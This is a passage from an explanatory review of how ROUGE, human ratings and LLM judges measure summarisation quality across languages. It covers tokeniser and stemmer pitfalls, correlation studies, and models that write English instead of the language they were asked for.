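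Another user traced the zeros to the a-to-z rule and posted a few lines of code that add the Arabic letters to it. A third user tried the fix on Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and still got zeros. Hugging Face's function now accepts a different tokeniser, but its documentation doesn't list this option among the arguments. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, the documentation for torchmetrics, gives the default as replacing "non-alpha-numeric characters" with spaces. A reader could easily assume that an Arabic letter counts as alphanumeric and is kept. Torchmetrics also has separate settings for this clean-up and for the tokeniser, so a user who supplies a Thai tokeniser but keeps the default clean-up would apparently pass the tokeniser a blank text.

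Palen-Michel and Lignos warn in *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* that Hugging Face's ROUGE function can give "zero or near zero scores" in non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokeniser. Scores can be slightly above zero because the function's clean-up keeps digits and Latin letters. If an Arabic summary and its reference both mention Covid-19, with the name in Arabic letters, and contain no other digits or Latin letters, only "19" remains of each text. R-1 is then 100 for that article, whatever else the summary contains, but R-2 is zero because it compares pairs of tokens. A few such articles in a test set raise the average R-1 a little.

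The rule also corrupts words in languages with accented Latin letters. The French word "été" (summer) becomes "t", and "côté" (side) becomes "c" and "t", so two unrelated words share a token. Turkish, Vietnamese and Yoruba have many more such letters. This error is harder to notice than a score of zero because the resulting score looks plausible.

A quick test of the scoring software is to score the references against themselves, which should give 100 in every language. But some very low scores come from the model's output rather than the software. ChatGPT's Burmese score fell almost to zero when *ChatGPT Beyond English* translated the instruction. The scorer was presumably the same in both runs, so the drop must come from what the model wrote.

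### Finding the words

Hasan and colleagues adapted Google's package for XL-Sum. *Multilingual ROUGE Scoring*, a later copy of their version, removes only punctuation, which it identifies using the tables in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code. This is enough to recover the scores in the table for the Arabic greetings. It is also safer than keeping only letters and digits, which would split Hindi words at every vowel sign because Unicode classes those signs as marks, not letters.

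Languages such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Burmese, Khmer and Lao are written without spaces between words. If the scorer splits only at spaces, a whole phrase counts as one word and matches only an identical phrase. XL-Sum's version of ROUGE therefore includes word segmenters, programs that decide where one word ends and the next begins, for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese. It has none for Khmer or Lao, which are in the LR-Sum dataset.

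Segmenters can disagree on what a word is. The Japanese phrases "toshokan o heisa shimashita" (closed the library) and "gakko o kaisetsu shimashita" (opened a school) have almost nothing in common in meaning. A coarse segmenter might treat each verb as one word:

- toshokan / o / heisa-shimashita
- gakko / o / kaisetsu-shimashita

Only the particle "o" matches, so R-1 is 2/6, or 33.3, and R-2 is zero. A finer segmenter might also split off the parts of the verb that mark politeness and past tense:

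- toshokan / o / heisa / shi / mashi / ta
- gakko / o / kaisetsu / shi / mashi / ta

The summary has not changed, but four of the six units now match and R-1 is 66.7. R-2 rises to 40 because "shi mashi" and "mashi ta" occur in both the summary and the reference.

Hasan and colleagues used a segmenter called Fugashi, and they suspect this effect raised their Japanese scores, such as an R-1 of 47.17 against 36.99 in English. They note that Japanese scores are similarly high in machine translation, where researchers use BLEU, another measure of word overlap. They did not rescore the same summaries with a coarser segmenter, so the size of the effect is unknown.

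There is no standard segmenter. The evaluation library LangCheck offers two for Japanese, MeCab and Janome, and uses Janome by default for ROUGE. *Large Scale Multi-Lingual Multi-Modal Summarization Dataset* (Verma, Jangra and colleagues, 2023) combines separate tools for Indo-European languages, Indian languages, Japanese and Chinese into a package for 20 languages. Each tool may suit its own languages, but if one splits words more finely than another, it can produce a difference in score between two languages that has nothing to do with the summaries.

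### Word endings

Even when a scorer identifies words correctly, it counts only exact matches. Mondshine and colleagues point out that measures such as ROUGE rely on complete words. This is a bigger problem in languages that use word endings where English uses separate words. "The libraries" and "in the libraries" share two words, which gives an R-1 of 80. In Azerbaijani the same phrases are the single words "kitabxanalar" and "kitabxanalarda", which don't match, so R-1 is zero.

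A stemmer reduces this problem. Google's package includes an optional one, the Porter stemmer, but it removes English endings such as "-ing", "-ion" and "-ment" and does nothing useful for Azerbaijani. XL-Sum's version supports stemming in 18 languages, but only nine of them are among the dataset's 44: Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. It has a segmenter for four more of the dataset's languages, and neither tool for the other 31.

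The 31 include Amharic and Azerbaijani, whose low scores Hasan and colleagues partly attribute to the missing stemmers. Azerbaijani and Turkish are closely related and build words in much the same way, but the scorer can strip endings in Turkish and not in Azerbaijani. A comparison of their scores would therefore partly reflect how the scorer treats each language.

The lack of a stemmer doesn't always lead to a low score. Indonesian and Swahili have none in this scorer, yet both score above English. Stemmers can also raise scores wrongly by matching different words. The Porter stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers", so ROUGE counts them as a match. How much a stemmer changes the score depends on the language and the stemmer, so there is no fixed number of points to add for a language without one.

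### Counting pieces of words

The other common fix is to count subwords, or pieces of words, instead of whole words. Multilingual models come with a tokeniser that splits text into subwords, and the same tokeniser can prepare text for ROUGE. Shohan, Nayeem and colleagues (2024) used the tokeniser of multilingual BERT (M-BERT in the MLSUM results above) in *XL-HeadTags*, which tests models that write headlines for BBC articles in 20 languages. They wanted a scorer that did not need a stemmer or word tokeniser for each language, and theirs covers 104 languages. Palen-Michel and Lignos used mT5's tokeniser for all their ROUGE scores.

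If the tokeniser splits "kitabxanalarda" into "kitab", "xana", "lar" and "da", the word shares three pieces with "kitabxanalar", and R-1 rises from zero to 6/7, or 85.7. But "yollarda" (on the roads) also ends in "lar" and "da", so it scores 4/7, or 57.1, against "kitabxanalarda", although one word is about roads and the other about libraries. A real tokeniser may split these words differently, but any tokeniser that separates common endings will produce some matches between unrelated words.

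The number of pieces per word also varies between languages. Shohan and colleagues report the average length of their articles both in words and in multilingual BERT's pieces. Dividing one by the other gives the pieces per word, and the last column shows how many words a pair of pieces covers on average:

| Language | Words per article | Pieces per article | Pieces per word | Words covered by a pair |
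|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 569 | 909 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Indonesian | 779 | 1,432 | 1.84 | 1.09 |
| French | 575 | 1,115 | 1.94 | 1.03 |
| Turkish | 556 | 1,225 | 2.20 | 0.91 |
| Arabic | 653 | 1,499 | 2.30 | 0.87 |
| Bengali | 530 | 1,388 | 2.62 | 0.76 |
| Telugu | 536 | 1,568 | 2.93 | 0.68 |

When R-2 is computed on subword pieces, a match in English usually involves more than one word. In Telugu, a pair of pieces covers about two-thirds of a word, so a summary can get R-2 matches by using the same long word as the reference. Subword R-2 is therefore easier to score well on in Telugu than in English. The languages that benefit most are often those with less text, because a tokeniser tends to split their words into smaller pieces.

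A tokeniser may also not support a script at all. Some tokenisers replace every word they can't represent with the same "unknown" marker. If the scorer counts these markers as ordinary tokens, any two summaries in that script will match almost perfectly. This error is the opposite of the one in Google's package and is equally misleading.

The available results for Amharic show how much ROUGE scores can differ. The first row is for the multilingual mT5 in the XL-Sum paper. The second is for the version the XL-Sum team released, as reported in the model description *mT5 multilingual XLSum rust*. The third is for the multilingual mT5 that Palen-Michel and Lignos trained. All three use XL-Sum test articles.

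| Model | What the scorer counts | R-1 | R-2 | R-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, first published | words | 17.49 | 6.34 | 15.76 |
| mT5, released version | words (presumably) | 20.05 | 7.41 | 18.08 |
| mT5, later retraining | mT5 tokens | 39.50 | 21.93 | 29.93 |

R-2 is about three times as high in the third row as in the second, but the summaries also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scorer's effect. Palen-Michel and Lignos trained on LR-Sum as well as XL-Sum and used up to 1,024 tokens of each article, twice as many as Hasan and colleagues. Better training may account for some of the increase, but probably not most of it, because Amharic R-2 rose by only about a quarter when Hasan and colleagues moved from training on Amharic alone to training on all languages.

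Counting pieces also changes where Amharic ranks. It has the lowest R-2 of the 14 languages for which Hasan and colleagues published scores. In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* it comes fourth of nine XL-Sum languages:

| Language | Script | R-2 of the retrained mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | Burmese | 25.74 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 24.23 |
| Pashto | Arabic | 24.13 |
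| Amharic | Ethiopic | 21.93 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 21.69 |
| Igbo | Latin | 21.00 |
| Somali | Latin | 19.08 |
| Scottish Gaelic | Latin | 17.94 |
| Oromo | Latin | 15.34 |

The four languages in non-Latin scripts have the four highest scores. The model may really be better in these languages, and the much larger mT5-XXL also did best in Burmese in *ChatGPT Beyond English*. But the same pattern would appear if mT5's tokeniser cut these scripts into smaller pieces, and the table can't distinguish between the two explanations. Of the four languages, only Amharic also has a word-based score in the XL-Sum paper, and the study that produced this table has no English score for comparison.

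### Which comparisons hold

ROUGE can compare two models in the same language if both summarise the same articles and the same scorer counts the matches. Any bias in the scorer then affects both models, although not always equally. On mT5 tokens, the retrained mT5 has an R-2 of 21.00 in Igbo and 24.13 in Pashto, against 19.44 and 19.38 for Aya-101, so it matches the BBC's wording better in both languages, though only by a small margin in Igbo. Palen-Michel and Lignos also found that Llama 3 beats Mixtral on ROUGE-L in all nine XL-Sum languages they tested, which is a valid finding because each comparison is within a single language.

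By contrast, Aya-101's lead in these two languages over Hasan and colleagues' mT5 in English is not meaningful, because the English score is based on matching words and the Aya-101 scores are based on matching pieces of words. A reader who took the scores at face value would conclude that a prompted model summarises Igbo better than a fine-tuned one summarises English.

Using the same scorer means using the same settings as well as the same package. Google's package has two versions of ROUGE-L, one that scores the text as a whole and one that works sentence by sentence, and they can give different results for summaries with several sentences. OpenMMLab's ROUGE-L finds the longest unbroken run of matching words, then looks for further matches on either side of it, which can miss the longest common subsequence. If a paper reports only "ROUGE-L", readers can't tell which of these it used.

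A model's raw ROUGE scores in two languages are not comparable, even when they come from the same table. Hasan and colleagues' mT5 scores 17 points higher on R-2 in Japanese than in Amharic. Given the missing stemmer and the fine segmentation, the true gap is probably smaller, but its size cannot be worked out from the scores. Using one subword tokeniser for both languages would not solve this, because the pieces would still differ in size. In *Re-Evaluating Evaluation for Multilingual Summarization*, Forde, Zhang and colleagues criticise researchers for applying automatic measures "indiscriminately" across languages despite such differences, and question whether the measures agree with human ratings outside English.

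Comparing the ratio of two models' scores across languages is somewhat safer than comparing the scores themselves, because dividing one score by the other removes a bias that affects both in proportion. In 2023, ChatGPT's score was about 41 per cent of mT5-XXL's in English and 14 per cent in Bengali. But *ChatGPT Beyond English* took the mT5-XXL scores from earlier work, which may have used a different scorer. If it did, these percentages compare scores on two different scales.

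Gains over a simple baseline in the same language are also hard to compare across languages. Turkish words carry more information than German ones, so one wrong ending loses a whole match, and a point of ROUGE-L may represent a larger improvement in Turkish than in German. M-BERT's gain over Lead-3 on MLSUM is more than twice as large in German as in Turkish, but that doesn't mean M-BERT is twice as useful in German.

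## Do human readers and model judges see the same gap?

Raw ROUGE scores can't measure how much worse a model writes in one language than in another, so researchers have also asked speakers of each language to rate the summaries. Most of these studies test whether ROUGE scores agree with readers' ratings within one language. The ratings also allow some comparison between languages, though that was rarely the aim.

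The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, calculated over a set of summaries that each have a rating and a metric score. It is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if higher scores tend to go with lower ratings. The square of r is the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores account for, so with an r of 0.2 they account for 4 per cent.

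### How closely ROUGE follows readers

Mondshine and colleagues chose eight languages, two from each of four grammatical types, with one in each pair that they class as high-resource and one that they class as low-resource. In the isolating languages, Chinese and Yoruba, most words have a single part. In the agglutinative languages, Japanese and Turkish, words are strings of parts with clear boundaries. Fusional languages merge several meanings into one ending, as in Spanish "habló", where the "ó" marks both the past tense and "he" or "she". Spanish and Ukrainian do this moderately, while Arabic and Hebrew do it heavily.

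GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro each summarised 400 articles per language, taken from XL-Sum or, for Hebrew, the similar HeSum dataset. Ratings in an earlier trial had been too close together to be useful, so Mondshine and colleagues damaged a third of the summaries. To make a summary less coherent, they replaced words with their dictionary forms ("The athlete be prepare for the championship") or changed the order of sentences. To make it less complete, they swapped names or inserted a sentence from another article.

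Raters read the article and scored each summary from 1 to 4 on coherence (grammar and readability) and on completeness (coverage of the main ideas). The study reports about 20,000 ratings, but its counts per language add up to 11,500, so the larger figure may count the two criteria separately. Japanese has only 188 because the team could find just one rater.

The table gives the correlations with coherence, then with completeness. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and Mondshine and colleagues used it to compare each summary with its reference.

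| Metric | Chinese, Yoruba | Japanese, Turkish | Spanish, Ukrainian | Arabic, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.20 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.25 / −0.20 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.19 / 0.15 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.23 / −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L with M-BERT's tokeniser | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.12 |
| BERTScore with M-BERT | 0.09 / 0.13 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.13 |
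| COMET | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.35 / 0.24 |

All the correlations are weak. The strongest, COMET's 0.35 for Arabic and Hebrew, accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Mondshine and colleagues conclude that metrics based on word overlap work poorly for heavily fusional languages, and they recommend neural metrics trained for evaluation.

The negative values for ROUGE come from Hebrew alone. ROUGE-L correlates with coherence at −0.26 in Hebrew and 0.06 in Arabic. With M-BERT's tokeniser, the correlation rises to 0.46 in Hebrew but only to 0.09 in Arabic. If heavy inflection were the whole explanation, Arabic should behave more like Hebrew. Plain ROUGE may have deleted the Hebrew letters, as Google's default tokeniser does. The score would then depend on little besides shared digits, and could correlate with the ratings positively or negatively.

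The Hebrew coherence ratings also have a standard deviation that is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4. Their mean is 3.8, which allows a standard deviation of about 0.75 at most, but the reported value is 1.1. Either the Hebrew raters used a different scale or the table contains an error.

Mondshine and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 400 samples per language to detect a correlation reliably. With 400 summaries, a correlation has to reach about 0.1 to be distinguishable from zero, and the correlations for two languages have to differ by about 0.14 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Many differences in studies of this kind are smaller than that. The Japanese ratings number well under 400.

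An earlier study, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (Koto, Lau and Baldwin, 2021), found much closer agreement. It used 135 articles in each of eight languages and summaries from two models that predate today's LLMs. Three people rated each summary for how much of its content appears in the reference (focus) and how much of the reference's content it contains (coverage). ROUGE-1 correlated with coverage at 0.72 on average, ranging from 0.58 in Russian to 0.89 in German. BERTScore with M-BERT averaged 0.76.

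The likely reason is that these raters never saw the article. They judged how much of one text's information is also in another, which is close to what ROUGE counts. Koto and colleagues chose this design partly because earlier attempts to rate summaries against articles had produced poor annotations. Their result shows that shared words are a decent stand-in for shared content in all eight languages, but not whether a summary that resembles the reference is a good one. When Mondshine and colleagues had raters read the articles, the ratings had little connection to how closely a summary resembled the reference.

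Forde and colleagues also ran a small pilot study of human ratings in English, Chinese and Indonesian. Raters saw each article with its summaries and compared the summaries head to head on four criteria, and the team ranked the results with the Elo system used in chess. They found ROUGE, BERTScore and LLM-based scores unreliable in English and worse in the other two languages. Koto and colleagues found the reverse for ROUGE-1, whose correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0.79 in Chinese, 0.72 in Indonesian and 0.62 in English. The different rating tasks probably explain this disagreement too.

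In all three studies, a metric's performance in English was a poor predictor of its performance in other languages. In the two larger studies, neural metrics usually matched readers' judgments better than ROUGE did, although Mondshine and colleagues found exceptions for coherence in Chinese and Yoruba.

### Readers' ratings compared between languages

The largest set of ratings comes from *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation* (Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues, 2022), which covers every language in XL-Sum. They fine-tuned mT5-XXL and calculated its ROUGE-L scores on mT5's word pieces, because many of the languages have no word tokeniser. *ChatGPT Beyond English* compares these scores with ChatGPT's.

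For 100 articles per language, three native speakers rated each summary. They first read the summary alone and judged whether it was comprehensible. Then they read the article and judged whether it supported everything in the summary, and whether the summary was good. The table lists 13 languages from the highest ROUGE-L to the lowest. Comprehensibility is an average out of 1, and the last two columns are shares of summaries.

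| Language | ROUGE-L | Comprehensible | Article supports everything | Good summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 41.40 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Japanese | 41.19 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hindi | 36.88 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Swahili | 35.64 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Amharic | 35.60 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Bengali | 34.19 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| French | 34.12 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| English | 32.51 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
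| Arabic | 32.00 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Turkish | 30.80 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Thai | 30.59 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Azerbaijani | 29.95 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Kyrgyz | 26.48 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Reader ratings and ROUGE scores rank the languages very differently. Kyrgyz has the lowest ROUGE-L, but its readers approved more summaries than readers of any other language except Bengali. Japanese has almost the highest ROUGE-L, but its readers approved only 11 per cent. Across these 13 languages, the correlation between ROUGE-L and the share of good summaries is about −0.4, mostly because of Japanese and Kyrgyz. The correlation is also weak for individual summaries, at 0.12 to 0.15 depending on the question.

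These ratings show no disadvantage for languages with little text. Kyrgyz, Swahili and Bengali all score higher than English. But different people rated each language, and some groups may have been stricter. Aharoni and colleagues also collected ratings of the BBC's own summaries, which give some idea of how large this effect is. Readers called 61 per cent of the BBC's Bengali summaries good, 46 per cent of the Turkish, 27 per cent of the English, 14 per cent of the Arabic and 7 per cent of the Japanese. The model's summaries were rated highly in the same languages as the BBC's, so much of the variation comes from the raters or from the BBC's summaries.

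Amharic and Azerbaijani, which have little training data, have the lowest comprehensibility scores in the table. Raters gave the BBC's own summaries almost identical scores (0.75 in Amharic and 0.68 in Azerbaijani), so the low scores don't by themselves show that the model writes poorly in these languages. The model fell clearly short of the BBC in Hindi (0.78 against 0.87) and Japanese (0.85 against 0.94), both of which have far more training text.

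The average ratings from Mondshine and colleagues give a rougher comparison for prompted models. With Hebrew excluded, coherence averages about 3.1 in the four high-resource languages and 3.2 in the three low-resource ones, and completeness averages about 3.1 in both groups. Yoruba, which makes up almost none of GPT-3's training text, scored 3.0 for coherence and 3.1 for completeness, close to Chinese at 3.2 for both. Mondshine and colleagues suspect that the Yoruba summaries were poor despite these ratings. Arabic received the lowest ratings, 2.6 and 2.7, although ChatGPT's ROUGE-L on XL-Sum in 2023 was higher in Arabic than in Turkish or Spanish.

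Readers therefore seem to see a smaller gap between high- and low-resource languages than ROUGE scores suggest for prompted models, and their ratings rank the languages differently. This evidence is weak because the ratings from Mondshine and colleagues include damaged summaries, and neither study had the same people rate two languages. Bilingual raters could show whether a 3 in Yoruba means the same as a 3 in English. Neither study included cases with ROUGE scores close to zero, where readers would probably see a very large gap if the summary was in a language they could not read.

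### Faithfulness

ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the article supports everything in it. Researchers call unsupported content "hallucination", whether it contradicts the article or adds to it.

Raters recruited by Aharoni and colleagues judged only 44 per cent of the fine-tuned mT5-XXL's summaries to be fully supported by the source article, averaged over XL-Sum's languages. The figure for the BBC's own summaries was lower, at 31 per cent. Hasan and colleagues had found extra information in only about a third of the BBC summaries they checked, so these raters may have applied a stricter standard. Either way, a model trained on the BBC summaries also learns to add information that isn't in the article.

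Aharoni and colleagues tried to reduce unsupported content in summaries with an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. They trained it on examples in 15 languages, used it to discard BBC summaries that did not seem to follow from their articles, and fine-tuned mT5-XXL on the rest. The share of summaries that readers judged fully supported rose from 44 to 52 per cent, and the share they judged good rose from 37 to 45 per cent, but ROUGE-L fell from 33.65 to 32.98.

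The entailment model's results are hard to compare across languages. It accepted 69 per cent of the Japanese BBC summaries in the training data, more than in any other language, but Japanese readers judged only 7 per cent of those in the test sample fully supported. Its scores still correlated better with readers' judgements of support (0.36) than ROUGE scores did (0.15). A version of mT5-XXL that Aharoni and colleagues trained on the readers' ratings reached 0.57.

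Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, built a faithfulness metric called mFACT for Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. They scored pairs of English articles and summaries with four existing English metrics, kept the most and least faithful pairs, and machine-translated them into each language. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. It was right on 95 per cent of translated test pairs, against 53 per cent for a classifier trained on entailment data. The test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, which favours mFACT.

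Qiu and colleagues used mFACT to test three multilingual LLMs of the time, BLOOMZ, Phoenix and Vicuna. They report that the models hallucinate more outside English, especially in languages with fewer resources. They also found that standard methods for transferring summarisation skills between languages raised both ROUGE scores and hallucination.

Aharoni and colleagues found the opposite in Chinese, French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, where readers rated mT5-XXL's summaries fully supported more often than in English. One reason may be that the models differ, since mT5-XXL had been trained on XL-Sum in all of these languages. The measurements also differ, because Qiu and colleagues compared English summaries scored with the four English metrics to summaries in other languages scored with mFACT.

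### Language models as judges

Because human ratings are expensive, researchers increasingly ask an LLM to grade the summaries. The judge typically receives the task, the model's answer and a description of each score from 1 to 5, and returns a single number. Some prompts include a reference answer, and others have the judge choose the better of two answers. Researchers check the judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels, separately for each language.

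Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, tested ten LLM judges on RECON, a benchmark with 500 answers to general instructions in each of seven languages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation with human scores was 0.77 in English, 0.74 in Bengali and 0.67 in Telugu. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 70B, which fell from 0.71 in English to 0.49 in Telugu. Adding a reference answer to the prompt made most judges worse.

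*Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) explains that GPT-4o wrote each RECON answer to deserve a particular score and that this target score became the label, although Chang and colleagues describe the labels as human judgements. A high correlation on RECON therefore means that a judge can recover the quality each answer was meant to have.

Zubiaga and colleagues tested judges in English, Spanish and Basque on RECON and on FLASK, a set of 2,000 answers that people had scored. Neither benchmark is about summarisation. The table gives the correlations for judges that the team did not train further. Command A is a Cohere model. Prometheus 2 and M-Prometheus are open models built for grading, and M-Prometheus is built for several languages.

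| Judge | RECON: English | Spanish | Basque | FLASK: English | Spanish | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Command A | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Prometheus 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| M-Prometheus | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

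Every judge does worse in Basque than in English on both benchmarks. Every judge also does worse on FLASK, which has human labels, than on RECON. M-Prometheus matches GPT-5.2 on RECON in English but reaches only half of GPT-5.2's correlation on FLASK.

Some of the drop in Spanish and Basque may come from translation. People scored the English answers in FLASK, which Zubiaga and colleagues then translated by machine. A judge that correctly marks down a clumsy translation will therefore disagree with the human score. They also found that judges fine-tuned for the task did better on RECON when the scoring instructions stayed in English, with a correlation of 0.73 against 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated data.

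Palen-Michel and Lignos used M-Prometheus to score summaries in less-resourced languages, without giving it the references. It scored the larger LLMs higher, and ranked Aya-Expanse 32B above the fine-tuned mT5, which ROUGE and BERTScore mostly ranked first. In English, its scores rose roughly in line with the other metrics, but in the less-resourced languages they varied more and generally did not. Summaries it gave a 4 or 5 in those languages tended to score slightly lower on the other metrics.

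Palen-Michel and Lignos suggest that M-Prometheus is less reliable in these languages because its developers trained it mostly on six languages and tested it on about 30, most of them high-resource. They also say its scores may reflect qualities that comparison with a reference misses. They could not afford human ratings, so they could not tell which explanation was right. ROUGE scores match readers' judgements poorly, so disagreement with ROUGE is weak evidence against a judge. The FLASK results are better evidence because they show M-Prometheus's scores differing from people's, most of all in Basque.

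Direct evidence on summaries also shows weak agreement between model and human ratings, though it concerns an old model. Mondshine and colleagues gave Gemini 1.0 Pro the same instructions as their raters. For coherence, its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.19 in high-resource languages and 0.13 in low-resource ones. For completeness, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.12 respectively. The same model had written half of the summaries, and LLMs tend to overrate their own output.

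Few researchers check LLM judges in the languages where they need those judges most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviews 33 papers that use LLM judges in several languages or in low-resource ones. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or trusted labels in at least one language, though sometimes only in English. Eight papers contain no such check, and three of these use the judge on low-resource languages.

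Their review also cites a study of 25 languages in which the consistency of LLM judges averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Consistency was lowest in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. Another study in the review tested GPT-4 as a judge in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores when people disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. This bias would make the gap between languages look smaller than it is.

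## How does writing in the wrong language produce near-zero scores?

ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so an English summary of a Georgian article scores almost zero, however good it is. If a model mostly answers in English, its average falls towards zero even if its Georgian is decent. Several papers on smaller languages report near-zero scores, but only one below counts how often the models wrote English when summarising. For the others, readers have to infer the cause from the pattern of scores or a few sample outputs.

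### How often the models wrote English

In *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages*, Palen-Michel and Lignos tested Mixtral 8x7B, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and Aya-101 on 18 languages, chosen mostly because they have few articles in LR-Sum and XL-Sum. Four of the languages appear in both datasets, giving 22 test sets. The prompts included no worked examples. The prompt for Mixtral and Llama 3 names the target language three times and tells the model not to translate or explain anything. All three models were compressed to save memory, which may reduce quality somewhat.

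Palen-Michel and Lignos then used CLD3, a program that guesses the language of a text, to measure how much of the output was English. They also ran it on random characters to check that it did not label unfamiliar scripts as English.

The results depend heavily on script. In the nine test sets written in Latin letters, Mixtral's English share is between 2 and 17 per cent. In the other thirteen it is between 41 and 76 per cent, except in Macedonian, which uses Cyrillic, where it is 6.6 per cent. Llama 3 stays below 2 per cent in every Latin-script test set but reaches 45 per cent in Georgian, 49 in Lao and 54 in the Burmese part of LR-Sum. Aya-101 almost never writes English, and its highest share is 1.6 per cent, in Oromo.

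Palen-Michel and Lignos also read the English responses. Some were apologies. Given a Lao article, Mixtral replied that it had difficulty understanding the text, which appeared to be in Lao and contain unusual characters. Others were plausible English summaries, such as one about an American ambassador's visit to the Lao city of Luang Prabang. Llama 3 sometimes asked for the article, although it was already in the prompt, and offered to summarise it in Lao. Models sometimes began in the target language and switched to English partway through.

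A reader who knows English could use the summary about the ambassador but not the apology, yet both get about the same ROUGE score. Palen-Michel and Lignos do not say how many responses were of each kind, so although 64 per cent of Mixtral's responses to Lao articles were in English, it may not have understood that many of the articles.

By contrast, the larger models Gemma 3 27B, Aya-Expanse 32B and Llama 3.3 70B usually wrote the summary in the right language, although their prompt asked for two sentences without naming a language. They sometimes added English commentary, Gemma most often. This could be a translation or, particularly in Pashto, Sorani Kurdish and Amharic, a pronunciation guide.

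Commentary added to a summary lowers its score but does not bring it near zero. Suppose a summary and its reference each have 30 tokens and 10 of them match, so F1 is 20/60, or 33.3. If the model adds 60 tokens of English commentary to the same summary, F1 falls to 20/120, or 16.7. Palen-Michel and Lignos removed the commentary before scoring the larger models, so the published scores for those models do not include this penalty.

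### Splitting a score in two

The English shares allow a rough estimate of how well a model writes when it does use the target language. Let p be the correct-language rate, T the average score of the outputs in the target language (the conditional score), and W the average score of all the other outputs. The published score S is an average over all the articles, so:

S = p × T + (1 − p) × W

If wrong-language outputs score zero, the last term disappears and T = S / p.

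When asked for Georgian summaries, Mixtral writes 75.4 per cent of its output in English, and its ROUGE-L is 4.83. Dividing that score by 0.246, the share not in English, gives an estimated ROUGE-L of 19.6 for the summaries it does write in Georgian, almost the same as Aya-101's 19.85. This suggests that Mixtral writes Georgian summaries about as well as Aya-101 but produces them only about a quarter of the time.

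In Macedonian, p is 0.934 and ROUGE-L is 8.24, so T is 8.8, compared with 18.40 for Aya-101. English output can explain very little of that gap.

The table repeats the calculation for ten test sets. Aya-101 needs no correction because it wrote almost no English.

| Language | Mixtral: English (%) | R-L | Estimated T | Llama 3: English (%) | R-L | Estimated T | Aya-101 R-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
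| Khmer | 76.2 | 4.77 | 20.0 | 37.9 | 8.77 | 14.1 | 13.77 |
| Georgian | 75.4 | 4.83 | 19.6 | 45.0 | 10.69 | 19.4 | 19.85 |
| Lao | 63.9 | 4.85 | 13.4 | 49.2 | 10.07 | 19.8 | 20.86 |
| Armenian | 60.7 | 7.17 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 14.09 | 14.7 | 20.89 |
| Sinhala | 59.4 | 5.10 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 14.60 | 17.3 | 22.87 |
| Burmese (LR-Sum) | 58.6 | 4.09 | 9.9 | 54.0 | 8.88 | 19.3 | 13.79 |
| Pashto (XL-Sum) | 40.6 | 10.15 | 17.1 | 4.0 | 21.37 | 22.3 | 30.55 |
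| Igbo | 13.8 | 13.24 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 19.55 | 19.6 | 29.39 |
| Macedonian | 6.6 | 8.24 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 14.85 | 14.9 | 18.40 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 2.0 | 13.58 | 13.9 | 0.2 | 18.54 | 18.6 | 26.79 |

Mixtral's gap to Aya-101 is the sum of T − S, the points Mixtral loses by writing in English, and Aya-101's score minus T, the remainder. English output accounts for 14.8 of the 15.0 points in Georgian, 8.6 of 16.0 in Lao, and 0.6 of 10.2 in Macedonian.

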